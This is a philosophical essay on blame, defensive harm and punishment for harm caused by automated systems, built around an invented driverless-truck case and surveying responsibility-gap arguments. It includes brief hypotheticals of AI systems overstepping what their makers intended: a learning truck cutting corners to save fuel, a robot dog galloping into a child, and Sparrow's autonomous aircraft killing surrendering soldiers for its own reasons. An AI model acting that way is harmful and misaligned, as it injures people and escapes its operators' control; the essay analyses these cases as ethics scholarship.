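# Blame, defensive harm and punishment: three kinds of moral responsibility for harm caused by automated systems

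## Three questions about responsibility when a machine does harm

Moral responsibility is the link between an agent and an act or outcome that makes some response to the agent fitting or permissible. Philosophical accounts of it usually describe a person whose action has a direct and well-defined result, and automated systems do not fit that description well. An automated system is a machine that carries out a task, including choices that can harm people, without a human deciding each step. Developers build it, deployers decide to use it, and a supervisor often has the job of watching it and intervening. When such a system injures or kills someone, people who ask who is responsible may be asking who deserves blame, whom others may harm to stop or divert the threat, or whom others may punish afterwards. Each kind of responsibility has its own conditions, so answering one of these questions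 does not settle the other two.

### Senses of "responsible"

In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain to show how many senses the word "responsible" has. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night of his last voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, despite rumours that he was insane. A criminal court found him responsible for negligence, a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. Deborah G. Johnson's *Responsibility* uses the story to explain Hart's four senses: role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts the list to artificial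 intelligence. It takes mental capacity for granted and lists moral responsibility separately, which leaves causal, role, legal and moral responsibility.

A person is causally responsible for a harm if something they did, or failed to do, was one of its causes. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether the act or omission was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the harm. Many people can meet this test for a single accident, and so can a storm or a corroded sensor. Meeting it does not establish fault. In Johnson's example, a driver who goes through a stop sign because she is having a heart attack causes a crash but may deserve no blame.

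The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine of the 1980s, massively overdosed six patients within two years and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), one operator missed an overdose because she had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which did not involve patient safety, and tended to ignore them. Her inattention was a cause, but so were software errors, inadequate testing and a badly designed interface. Porter and colleagues warn that in such cases, people who hold only the human nearest the harm to account may be making a scapegoat of that person while others escape blame.

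Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, such as a supervisor's duty to watch a fleet of vehicles. Failing in such a duty can help make a person blameworthy, but only when other conditions are also met. Johnson describes a night guard at a bank who forgets to check a door, which lets a burglar in. The guard is to blame because he has ordinary powers of understanding and self-control, neglected a duty of his job, and thereby helped cause the theft.

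Legal responsibility means that the law can make someone pay, explain themselves or face a penalty. It is a poor guide to fault because, under strict liability, a company must pay for harm caused by its defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. Morality may also include a duty to compensate that can fall on someone who is not at fault.

Moral responsibility is harder to define, and philosophers divide it further. An act is *attributable* to a person when it shows something about her character or values. She is *answerable* for it when it reflects her own judgement of what mattered, so that others can sensibly ask for her reasons. She is *accountable* for it when others may hold her to a moral demand and respond adversely if she has not met it. Gary Watson drew the contrast between attributability and accountability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's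 *Moral Responsibility* explains. David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) adds answerability and treats all three as distinct. Smith's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012) replies with a defence of a unified account. The blame that people express after an accident belongs mainly with accountability. Watson separated accountability from attributability because adverse treatment raises a question of fairness to the person who receives it, whereas tracing an act to someone's character does not.

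### Excuse, culpability, desert and liability

A person does wrong by doing something they had a duty not to do, without sufficient justification. A justified act is permissible, while an excuse removes or reduces a person's fault for an impermissible act. *Desert and Avoidability in Self-Defense* (Gardner and Tanguay-Renaud 2011) gives the example of a woman who uses too much force against an attacker because she reasonably misjudges what he is about to do. Her act is impermissible, but she is not guilty.

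Both pleas presuppose someone who can act for reasons. In *Duty, Obedience, Desert, and Proportionality in War*, Jeff McMahan (2011) contrasts them with the case of a tiger that eats a missionary. The tiger needs no excuse because it has no moral obligations. Most writers whom Porter and colleagues survey put AI-based systems in much the same position, because they think such systems lack consciousness, understanding, or the capacity to act from reasons of their own. The three questions about an automated system are therefore questions about people.

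Culpability is fault in the agent. It can be intention, recklessness (knowingly running an unreasonable risk) or negligence (failing to take the care one should have). McMahan defines culpability for a threat of wrongful harm as moral responsibility for it without justification or excuse. He adds that responsibility for an outcome comes in degrees. A person in full possession of her faculties may bear very little responsibility for a harm she caused if she did not know, and could not be expected to know, that her action risked it. A person is blameworthy when she is a fitting target of resentment, indignation or criticism for a wrong she did without adequate excuse.

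The remaining pair of terms, desert and liability, carries most of the weight in what follows. If someone deserves a harm, the harm is fitting in itself, and there is some reason to impose it whatever else it achieves. Liability in the moral sense works differently. A person is liable to a harm when, through their own conduct, they have lost the right that others not harm them in a certain way for a certain purpose. Harm within those limits does not wrong them. Harm for another purpose still does: someone who may shoot an attacker to stop a murder may not shoot him for sport. (Lawyers also speak of liability, but they mean exposure to a legal claim or penalty.)

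McMahan's argument for separating liability from desert can be illustrated with a case that Gardner and Tanguay-Renaud call *Kill or Be Killed*. An attacker is about to kill a defender, who can survive only by killing him first. Suppose that she may do so. If she could instead save herself by knocking him out, she would no longer be permitted to kill him intentionally, although he would be just as guilty and deserve the same treatment. If his desert had justified the killing in the first case, there would still be a reason to kill him in the second, where nobody needs to die. That could not be a defensive reason, because defence is a means of averting a threat. McMahan concludes that the case for defensive harm rests on liability, and that liability does not require desert.

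Gardner and Tanguay-Renaud think this is too quick. They suggest that desert could permit harm without giving any reason to inflict it. The attacker's guilt would lift the ban on harming him, and the need for defence would provide the reason. McMahan accepts that the proposal is coherent but objects to its implications. A general rule that one may intentionally harm only those who deserve it would stop courts from making people compensate victims whom they had harmed without culpability. It would also rule out boxing, because no one could make a harm permissible by consenting to it. These are serious objections, and Gardner and Tanguay-Renaud end up agreeing that desert does not fix the limits of self-defence. They keep a subsidiary role for it, perhaps in explaining how much force is proportionate.

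McMahan's view implies that a person can become liable to defensive harm without being culpable, for instance because she permissibly chose to risk becoming a threat to others. Developers and deployers of automated systems routinely take risks of this general kind.

### Defence, blame and punishment

The defensive question arises while the threat still exists. Harming people is ordinarily clearly wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) presents defence of oneself or others as an intuitive exception whose grounds are surprisingly hard to explain. Liability to defensive harm is liability to harm that averts a threat of wrongful harm to others. *Duty and Liability* (2012) lists four conditions that McMahan sets for liability to a lethal attack: the threat would wrongfully harm someone, the person is responsible for creating it, killing that person is necessary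 to avert it, and doing so is proportionate. Once the threat has passed, harming someone can no longer avert it, so this ground for harm no longer applies.

Liability is also only one factor in what a defender may do. The philosopher Jonathan Quong cautions against confusing it with permissibility all things considered. Harming a liable attacker may be wrong because of its effect on bystanders, and it may sometimes be permissible to harm a person who is not liable, as the lesser evil, when the alternative is much worse.

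Blame is a response to a past wrong, in the form of resentment, indignation or criticism, and it requires fault. Philosophers disagree about whether it also needs a purpose. The twentieth-century philosophers Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart held that the point of praise and blame is to influence what people do next. R. Jay Wallace objects that this leaves out the attitude in blame, which concerns the wrongdoer and not others who might learn from the example. A theory that considers only good effects might even, in exceptional cases, recommend treating an innocent person as blameworthy. Wallace seems to be right, at least about what blame is.

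Punishment also comes afterwards, but it does more than criticise. Someone who is liable to punishment is liable to be harmed as censure for a past wrong. Many people think that no punishment is justified unless the person deserves it, but theories differ on whether desert is enough. On the "mixed" theories that Gardner and Tanguay-Renaud describe, a deserved punishment must also do some good to be justified, such as deterring others or preventing the offender from doing it again.

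| | What it licenses | When it arises | Does it need fault? | Does it need a purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | Resentment, indignation, criticism | After the wrong | Yes | No, except on forward-looking theories |
| Defensive harm | Harming a person to avert a threat | While the threat is live | Disputed; McMahan asks only for responsibility for the threat | Yes, averting the threat |
| Punishment | Harm that censures a past wrong | After the wrong | Yes, on the usual view | Disputed; mixed theories require a further good |

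Investigators can spend months finding out who knew what before anyone assigns blame or passes sentence. But someone deciding whether to divert a moving vehicle has only seconds, and will usually know almost nothing about the people who made or operate it.

### The truck case

In an invented case, a haulage company runs driverless trucks, and a courier rides in one to deliver the parcels. A software fault sends the truck towards a pedestrian. The developer knew of the fault, which appears about once in a million trips, and released the system without fixing it. A supervisor watching from a control room got an alert late. A manager at the haulage company had raised the supervisor's load from two trucks to eight.

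One in a million is a very small risk for any single trip. But a fleet of a thousand trucks that each make ten trips a day completes a million trips in a hundred days, so its developer should expect the fault to appear three or four times a year.

Does the developer deserve blame for releasing a system with a known but rare fault, or may a careful developer take that risk? If a bystander can divert the truck, but only toward the developer, who happens to be standing on the pavement, may the bystander do so? If the truck hits the pedestrian instead, may a court punish the developer?

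The manager did not write the software, but the manager's decision affected the chance that a person would notice an error in time. Is the manager to blame for that, and does the answer depend on what the manager knew about how many trucks one person can watch? May the bystander divert the truck towards the manager if that is the only way to save the pedestrian? May a court punish a staffing decision when nobody can show that a supervisor with two trucks would have reacted faster?

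The supervisor was closest to the event and had the least time. Can a person deserve blame for failing to act on a late alert? Did taking a job with known risks make the supervisor someone the bystander may harm to save the pedestrian? And if a prosecutor charges the supervisor, what wrong would the punishment censure?

The courier was only riding along. Is there anything to blame or punish the courier for? May the bystander force the truck into a wall, knowing that the crash will injure the courier?

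### Which responsibility should control preserve?

Meaningful human control is the kind of human control over an automated system that is meant to keep people responsible for what the system does. Much of its appeal is the hope that it will prevent responsibility gaps, cases where someone should be responsible for a harm but no one is. Anyone who defines it more precisely, for example through the tracking and tracing conditions, has to explain both what links the system to people and which kind of responsibility that link should support.

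The choice among these questions could affect the system's design. A company that wants its supervisors to be fair targets of blame might have to give them earlier alerts and fewer trucks. The defensive question may depend more on who chose to put the trucks on the road, and on whether anyone near the truck has a safe way to stop it. Punishment would require evidence of what particular people knew and decided. These aims can conflict. For example, a second supervisor in the control room might improve the pedestrian's chance of survival but make it harder to establish afterwards whose lapse it was.

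## What makes a person blameworthy for what an automated system did

A person is blameworthy for a harm when they did something wrong or wrongly failed to act, had enough control over their conduct, knew enough about what they were doing (or were at fault for not knowing), and have no adequate excuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, some philosophers treat knowledge as a component of control, although most keep the two apart. The distinction matters in practice for automated systems because a supervisor who cannot act in time needs a different remedy from one who cannot tell what the machine is doing.

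### A wrong act or omission

Nobody drove the truck into the pedestrian, so blaming a person for the collision requires finding something that person did or failed to do and explaining why it was wrong. The courier isn't to blame, because riding in a truck to deliver parcels breaks no duty to the pedestrian. The supervisor had a duty to stop a truck that was heading for someone if she could. The manager had a duty not to give her more trucks than one person can reasonably watch.

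The developer is a harder case. Every vehicle carries some risk, so releasing one that might kill someone cannot be wrong in itself. If nobody could repair the fault, and the trucks were still much safer than human drivers, the developer might have been justified in releasing them, in which case it would not need an excuse. But if a week's work would have removed the fault, it is hard to see what could justify skipping that work, since the fault could be expected three or four times a year in a fleet of a thousand trucks.

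Dividing work among several people makes wrongdoing harder to locate. One engineer chooses a camera, another sets the threshold for alerts, and a third designs the screen that displays them. Each choice may be reasonable given what that engineer knew, but the combination may still be dangerous. If no individual choice was wrong, there may be a responsibility gap, with no one to blame for the harm. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed this "problem of many hands" among four barriers to accountability for computer systems, as Devitt (2022) recounts. The others were bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and the ownership of software without liability for it.

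### Control over one's own conduct

John M. Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that responsibility requires *guidance control*, which means steering one's conduct in a particular direction, rather than *regulative control*, the power both to do something and to do something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces their view to an example that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Jones is considering an action, and Black is ready to make him do it if he shows signs of refusing. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones seems responsible even though he could not have done otherwise, but critics dispute whether he really had no alternative. An engineer who approves a faulty release might be in Jones's position if her employer would have shipped the software without her approval.

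On Fischer and Ravizza's account, a person has guidance control when the process that leads to her action, which they call a "mechanism", is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. To be moderately responsive, she must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, and some of them must be moral. Someone who would refuse a basketball ticket at a thousand dollars but buy it at two thousand lacks such a pattern. A person need not act on every good reason she recognises, since ordinary wrongdoers often fail to. The mechanism need only be one that would lead her to act differently in response to some incentive. Several critics think this requirement for acting on reasons is too weak compared with the requirement for recognising them.

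The mechanism behind a person's decision is her own if she has taken responsibility for it. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may respond morally to her because of them, and she must base both beliefs on suitable evidence. Hypnosis and brainwashing therefore undermine control, but tossing a coin does not. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by a coin toss cannot blame the coin. The same applies to a company that hands a decision to software it knows is unpredictable. The company may have little control over what the software does, but it had control over the decision to rely on it.

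Overload and lack of time affect the supervisor's control more directly. Her judgement may be excellent, but a late alert gives her no chance to use it, and the reason to stop the truck may be on one of eight screens while she is looking at another. Fischer and Ravizza's conditions do not fully explain what is missing here, because they concern how a person decides, and she also needed an opportunity to act on her decision.

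### Ill will and disregard

In a 1962 essay, P. F. Strawson argued that resentment and indignation respond to the quality of a person's will towards others. If someone injures you by accident, you may be angry about the injury, but you will not resent them as you would if they had done it out of contempt. On this view, the manager's blameworthiness depends mainly on what raising the load from two trucks to eight showed about the manager's regard for people on the road.

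The two approaches often agree. A manager who had read reports of missed alerts and raised the load anyway to save on wages had control and showed disregard, while a supervisor who did her best with eight screens had little control and showed no disregard.

Views that base blame on control and Strawson's view, which bases it on lack of concern for others, can give different verdicts when a careful person forgets something. Suppose a technician who cares a great deal about safety forgets to reconnect an alarm after a test. She had the capacity and the time to remember, so there is a case for blaming her on grounds of control. A defender of Strawson's view has to either argue that forgetting showed too little concern or excuse her. Arguing that she showed too little concern seems strained if she has been conscientious in every other way, so disregard is a strong reason for blame but probably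 not the only one.

### Knowledge and culpable ignorance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a case in which John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks her arm. To be blameworthy, John may have to be aware of what he is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the alternatives. If he reasonably thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse.

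Opaque outputs can put operators in John's situation. Devitt describes an AI model trained during the Covid-19 pandemic on scans of patients who were either standing or lying down. The patients lying down were more likely to be seriously ill, so the model learned to predict risk from a person's posture. A doctor who saw only the prediction could not have known that it was based on something so irrelevant.

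A system's unpredictable behaviour mainly affects whether a person is aware of the consequences of their actions. Philosophers disagree about how specific that awareness must be. Some think the person must have believed that exactly the kind of event that occurred might result, while others think it is enough to have believed that someone might be harmed. The developer in the truck case could not have known which pedestrian would be in the way, but did know that the fault could send a truck towards people. The less specific requirement seems right here, because under the stricter one a developer could avoid blame by never working out in detail how a known fault might hurt someone.

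A person may also be at fault for not knowing that their conduct is wrong. Holly Smith calls an earlier act or omission that causes such ignorance a "benighting act". For example, John might have thrown away the operating booklet without reading it, or the manager might have raised the workload without asking how many trucks a person can watch.

Michael Zimmerman used this idea in an argument that could excuse most people. He argues that someone who acts from ignorance is blameworthy only if the ignorance is culpable, and that ignorance is culpable only if it came from a blameworthy benighting act, an earlier act that left the person ignorant. But if the person did not realise at the time that the benighting act was wrong, that ignorance must also have come from a blameworthy act. Blame therefore requires that the person at some point consciously did what they believed to be wrong all things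 considered. People may rarely do this, and outsiders can seldom prove that someone did.

Most philosophers reject this conclusion, though they disagree about where the argument fails. Alexander Guerrero thinks a person can be blameworthy for doing something they are unsure is permissible, even if they don't believe it is wrong. William FitzPatrick thinks vices such as arrogance or laziness can make ignorance culpable, provided the person could reasonably have been expected to do better. Neil Levy replies that someone who does not recognise these traits as vices has no reason, from their own point of view, to correct them.

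Guerrero's reply covers most cases involving automated systems. A manager who quadruples a safety worker's load would normally suspect that doing so might be dangerous, and that suspicion is enough to create a duty to check. The deeper disagreement matters only if the manager had no suspicion at all.

### Excuses

An excuse shows that a person, though a responsible agent, did not ignore what they owed to others on this occasion. Philosophers distinguish excuses from exemptions, which apply to people from whom others cannot reasonably demand better behaviour, such as young children.

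Many excuses depend on a lack of control or knowledge that was not the person's fault, while others depend on pressure or difficulty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a person with agoraphobia who sees that he should go into the street to rescue someone but finds it extremely hard. A supervisor whose employer threatens to dismiss her for stopping the system needlessly is under much less pressure. She may have a partial excuse for hesitating when the evidence is unclear, but hardly for ignoring a clear alarm.

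"The system recommended it" works as an excuse only if the person had a fair chance to question the recommendation and no good reason to doubt it. Devitt worries that large language models will make people less likely to question recommendations, because the models' fluent explanations fit the way people prefer to take in information. An operator may accept an answer without noticing what it leaves out.

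### Operators who cannot decide well

Devitt writes about soldiers who work with AI, but her account also fits the control room. Militaries often explain civilian deaths by pointing to "bad apples" who killed deliberately or "mad apples" who could no longer make sound decisions. She adds "cooked apples", conscientious operators whose institution puts them in situations where they cannot make good decisions. They may take blame they do not deserve, or suffer moral injury, the psychological harm of feeling that their work has compromised their ethics.

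Devitt holds that a person is blameworthy only if they understood the situation, were able to intervene, and had agency over the decision. A person left poorly informed by others is not blameworthy unless their own conduct kept them from learning more.

Her main civilian example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona as she walked her bicycle across a road. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. A year earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, removing the colleague who could share the monitoring and help the operator stay alert. The company knew, or should have known, that attention fades during long periods of monitoring. Researchers have studied this "vigilance decrement" since the 1940s, after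 British naval radar operators missed more signals the longer they were on watch.

Nobody could have avoided the collision by responding to an alert that came 0.2 seconds before it, so any blame for the operator has to rest on the time before the alert, when she was not watching the road. Devitt's argument supports reducing that blame more clearly than removing it. People don't decide to let their attention drift, but using a phone is usually a choice, even if hours alone in a car that rarely makes mistakes make it tempting. Uber's staffing decision deserves criticism in either case.

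Devitt also proposes interviewing operators about when in a decision they felt free, capable and responsible. These interviews could reveal problems before an accident, but they would not settle who was blameworthy, because a person can feel capable of watching eight trucks when they are not.

### Blame for earlier choices

A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when it hits someone, but that does not excuse her. She was in control when she chose to drink, and she knew she would be driving. Philosophers call this explanation of blame *tracing*. If someone had secretly drugged her tea, she would have an excuse, because the crash could not be traced to such a choice.

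Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to people who work with automated systems. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system can steer it away from another plane faster than a pilot could. Before flying, the pilot should check that the cockpit will allow him to do his duty, or have someone check it for him. If he skips this and is later locked into a system that prevents him from avoiding a collision, he may be to blame because he did not check. But he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If he did his part and they failed to do their jobs, they may be to blame instead.

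In the truck case, tracing points mainly to the manager, who had time to think and could have asked for advice. The supervisor might be partly to blame if she knew that she could not watch eight trucks and said nothing, though less so if she would have lost her job for objecting.

Tracing works only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable when the person made the earlier choice. Suppose the manager raised the load while the trucks ran only inside a fenced yard, and another executive later moved them onto city streets without telling anyone in the control room. The manager could have foreseen damaged vehicles but perhaps not an injured pedestrian. A later software update that changes how the trucks behave can also lead to harm that the manager could not reasonably have foreseen.

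Manuel Vargas argues that this problem is common. In many cases where tracing looks plausible, he says, the person could not have known enough at the earlier time. Timpe (2011), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, outlines two replies and concludes that tracing is much less problematic when we look more closely at the knowledge condition. Whether tracing succeeds depends largely on how precisely someone must foresee the harm. It would almost always fail if the manager had to foresee this collision on this street, but it will often succeed if the manager only had to foresee that an overloaded supervisor might miss an alert and someone might get hurt.

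Other philosophers try to explain culpable ignorance without tracing. *Tracing the Epistemic Condition* considers whether recklessness or negligence could explain it. On that approach, the manager would be to blame for a reckless decision as soon as they made it, even if no truck ever hit anyone. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy argues that the usual tracing account relies on too narrow an idea of control. Rudy bases culpable ignorance on the person's capacities instead.

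### Degrees of blameworthiness

The conditions so far suggest a yes-or-no answer, but blame comes in degrees. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define a degree between 0 and 1. It depends on how much more likely the person's action made the harm than an alternative would have, with a reduction if the alternative was costly:

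δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr([A = a]φ) − Pr([A = a′]φ))

db_N(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

db_N(a, φ) = the largest value of db_N(a, a′, φ) over all available actions a′

The symbols have the following meanings:

- A is the variable for what the person does, a is the action they took, a′ is another action they could have taken, and φ is the outcome, here a harm.
- Pr is a probability, fixed before the action, over the possible ways that the world might work and the possible background circumstances. Pr([A = a]φ) is the probability that doing a results in φ.
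- δ is the amount by which a made the harm more likely than a′ would have. It is 0 if a′ was no safer.
- c(a) is the expected cost of a, which is the average loss of utility from its effects on features such as effort, danger and distress.
- N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger it is, the less costs reduce blame.
- db_N is the degree of blameworthiness for the chosen N, first relative to one alternative and then overall.

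For the truck's supervisor, a is waiting and a′ is stopping the truck. The chance of harm is 0.30 if she waits and 0.05 if she stops it, so δ = 0.25. Stopping costs her 2 units more than waiting. With N = 10, the cost factor is (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8, and her degree of blameworthiness is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. With N = 100, her degree would be 0.245. Suppose N = 10 and she could also have slowed the truck, which would cost 0.5 units more than waiting and leave a 0.08 chance of harm. That alternative would give 0.22 × 0.95 = 0.209. Her degree would then rise to 0.209, because the definition takes the largest value across the alternatives.

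Suppose the manager's decision covered every supervisor in a thousand-truck fleet, and let φ be the outcome that the fault leads a truck to hit at least one pedestrian during the year. If the probability of φ is 0.60 with eight trucks per supervisor and 0.30 with two, hiring the extra supervisors costs 6 units more, and N = 10, then the manager's degree of blameworthiness for φ is (0.60 − 0.30) × (10 − 6)/10 = 0.12.

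These numbers are invented, and the lower figure does not show that the manager is less to blame than the supervisor, because the two figures concern different outcomes. If φ were instead that the fault makes one particular truck hit a pedestrian on one particular trip, the manager's degree of blameworthiness could not exceed one in a million, because the fault itself is that rare. The manager's blame is easier to see for a policy over a year than for a single collision.

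Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's treatment of cost is also open to question. They use cost to explain why people do not usually blame Bob for refusing to give up his life to save Tom, but they leave the choice of which costs to count partly to whoever builds the model. If the wages that the manager saved counted, a manager would become less blameworthy the more the company saved by endangering people, so ordinary savings should probably count for little.

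The choice of probabilities matters just as much. A drunk driver may sincerely think an accident is unlikely, and a lazy doctor may not have read the warnings about a drug. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities that the doctor should have had after reading the literature. This is sensible, but before the calculation can start, someone has to decide what the person ought to have known.

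The formula also omits intention and justification. By this definition, an agent who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy for the one death, although he meant only to save the five, and whether or not he was justified. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately and treat blameworthiness, intention and causation as ingredients of moral responsibility.

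Blame is also harder to assign when a group causes the harm. If every fisherman expects the others to overfish, each can correctly think that his own restraint would change very little. Each then gets a low blameworthiness score, even though the group's score is close to 1. Engineers who share responsibility for a release could reason the same way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

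The supervisor's score would be 0.20 even if the truck missed the pedestrian. Zimmerman would accept this, since he denies that the consequences of a wrong decision add to a person's blameworthiness. Many people would still blame her more if the pedestrian died.

### Causation, and whether the machine could be responsible

Actual causation is central to the account of responsibility in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023). On this account, an agent is responsible for an outcome if they had control over the action, the action caused the outcome, and they believed they could have avoided responsibility by acting differently.

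Beckers starts from the same test of causation as Porter and colleagues, in which a cause must be a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. An action can meet this test directly or through a chain of steps. There must also be an alternative action that would not have produced the outcome by the same route or part of it. If the alert came so late that the truck would have hit the pedestrian whatever the supervisor did, her waiting was not a cause, and she would not be responsible for the injury, even though her score on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula would still be 0.20.

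The agent meets the knowledge condition if, by their own estimate, either of two things is true of some alternative:

- It would have made the outcome less likely.
- It would have left the outcome equally likely, but made it less likely that the agent's own action would cause it.

The second clause deals with shared decisions. Suppose five engineers vote to release a faulty system, three votes are enough, and each is certain the others will vote yes. No single vote changes the probability of release, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives every engineer a blameworthiness of 0. Beckers's definition clearly improves on this result. It makes each engineer responsible for the release, because each could have avoided being one of its causes without making the release more likely.

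Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility by comparing an agent's action with the one that makes the outcome least likely or, if several tie, the one among them least likely to cause it. The degree is the increase in the probability of the outcome plus α times any increase in the probability of causing it, where α sets how much causing the outcome matters. For the supervisor, the first increase is 0.25. If the remaining 0.05 consists of cases where the truck hits the pedestrian whatever she does, the second increase is also 0.25, and her degree of responsibility is 0.25 + 0.25α. The burden of stopping the truck does not reduce it, because Beckers leaves such burdens to a later theory of blame.

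Beckers wants a definition that could apply to AI systems themselves and that those systems could use in making decisions. An AI system can meet the causal condition, since a truck's software can cause a collision. It might also meet the knowledge condition if it estimates the chance of a collision for each manoeuvre and if such estimates count as beliefs. Beckers simply assumes that an AI system controls any action that results from its program running correctly.

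That assumption is much weaker than guidance control. Fischer and Ravizza require an agent who recognises moral reasons and sees that others may respond morally to what she does. Software that compares collision probabilities need not do either. Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame and a precondition for it, so he does not claim that a system that meets his conditions is blameworthy. Even his modest control condition may not be met in the truck case, because a software fault sent the truck towards the pedestrian.

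## Whether automation leaves harm with no one to blame

The truck case as it stands is a poor example of a responsibility gap, because the developer knew of the fault and released the system anyway. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann 2023), a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapons, distinguishes easy cases, in which someone uses a system as a tool for a crime, from hard cases, in which a system causes harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly.

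A small change makes the truck case hard. Suppose the trucks keep learning while they drive. One of them learns to save fuel by taking corners close to the kerb, and it hits a pedestrian on a narrow street. The developer had tested the system thoroughly, the manager had given each supervisor only two trucks, and the supervisor was watching the right screen but had no time to react.

### Machines that learn in use

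Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, set out the problem for learning machines. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between courses of action in the light of them.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer controls the design, and the operating instructions give the operator control over its use by telling her what it will do.
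3. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour during use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict everything it will do.
4. For some of what the machine does, therefore, neither has enough control.
5. Nobody else has more control than they do, so it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

A candle illustrates the second step. Someone who uses a candle properly and still burns down his house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because a user with an ordinary understanding of candles has no reason to expect an explosion.

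Matthias describes programmers gradually losing control. In a system built from explicit rules, programmers can find a bad rule and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, which engineers cannot read and can only probe with tests. With reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, often while it is already in use, so some errors are part of how it operates. One of his examples is a group of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but could not have predicted that an executive would wait half an hour on the 34th floor and miss a meeting. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child.

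Matthias's example of a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images fits the argument less well. Its designers accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. They could not have known which healthy patients would get a false diagnosis, but they chose the trade-off, and that choice can be right or wrong. Matthias accepts in a note that the manufacturer of the lifts might similarly be responsible for selling them without proper warning of the dangers, but he treats this as a separate matter. He also argues, correctly, that a good statistical record does not rule out errors, but a developer can take proper care without ruling them out.

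The third step also depends partly on people's choices. Miller (2025) points out that a weapon may be fairly predictable if its designers prevent it from learning during a mission. A truck company could likewise collect data on the road and test each update before installing it. If the company instead lets the trucks learn on public streets because testing is slow, it has chosen the unpredictability that would supposedly excuse it.

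Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is, because someone who is not at fault can still have a duty to compensate. He also recognises that some accidents have always had no culprit. If a technician steering a vehicle on Mars loses it in a sandstorm because signals take twenty minutes to arrive, nobody is responsible, and society shares the cost. He worries that such harms will become common where people expect someone to be responsible.

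### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the direction of an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and signalled that they want to surrender. It makes no targeting error. It has reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners, but none that could justify the killing. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow's argument has these premises:

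1. It is ethical to use a kind of weapon only if someone can, at least typically, justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible for it either.
4. The machine cannot be responsible.
5. There is no other plausible candidate.

He concludes that using such weapons in war would be unethical.

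Sparrow defends the first premise by arguing that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. He adds that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why they were killed. The rules of war also need someone to apply to, because a rule against attacking civilians has little force if nobody counts as the attacker. He accepts that wars include accidental deaths for which no one is responsible, but he objects to weapons that make such deaths typical.

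He thinks that blaming the programmers would be fair only if they had been negligent. If they told the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyer accepted that risk. More importantly, a weapon that learns and chooses for itself can act in ways the programmers never intended. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The officer seems a better candidate, since an officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for the weapons that existed when he wrote, but fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence what the weapon does but don't determine it.

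The remaining candidate for blame is the machine. People could dock its wages, lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow says none of this would be punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would defeat one purpose of building it, which was to avoid risking soldiers' lives.

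Requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects militaries to abandon the requirement as combat gets faster and enemies learn to jam communications. Approval may also mean little if the person depends on the machine for information. A pilot may decide to fire because a display has wrongly marked an aircraft as hostile, and it is then unclear again who is responsible.

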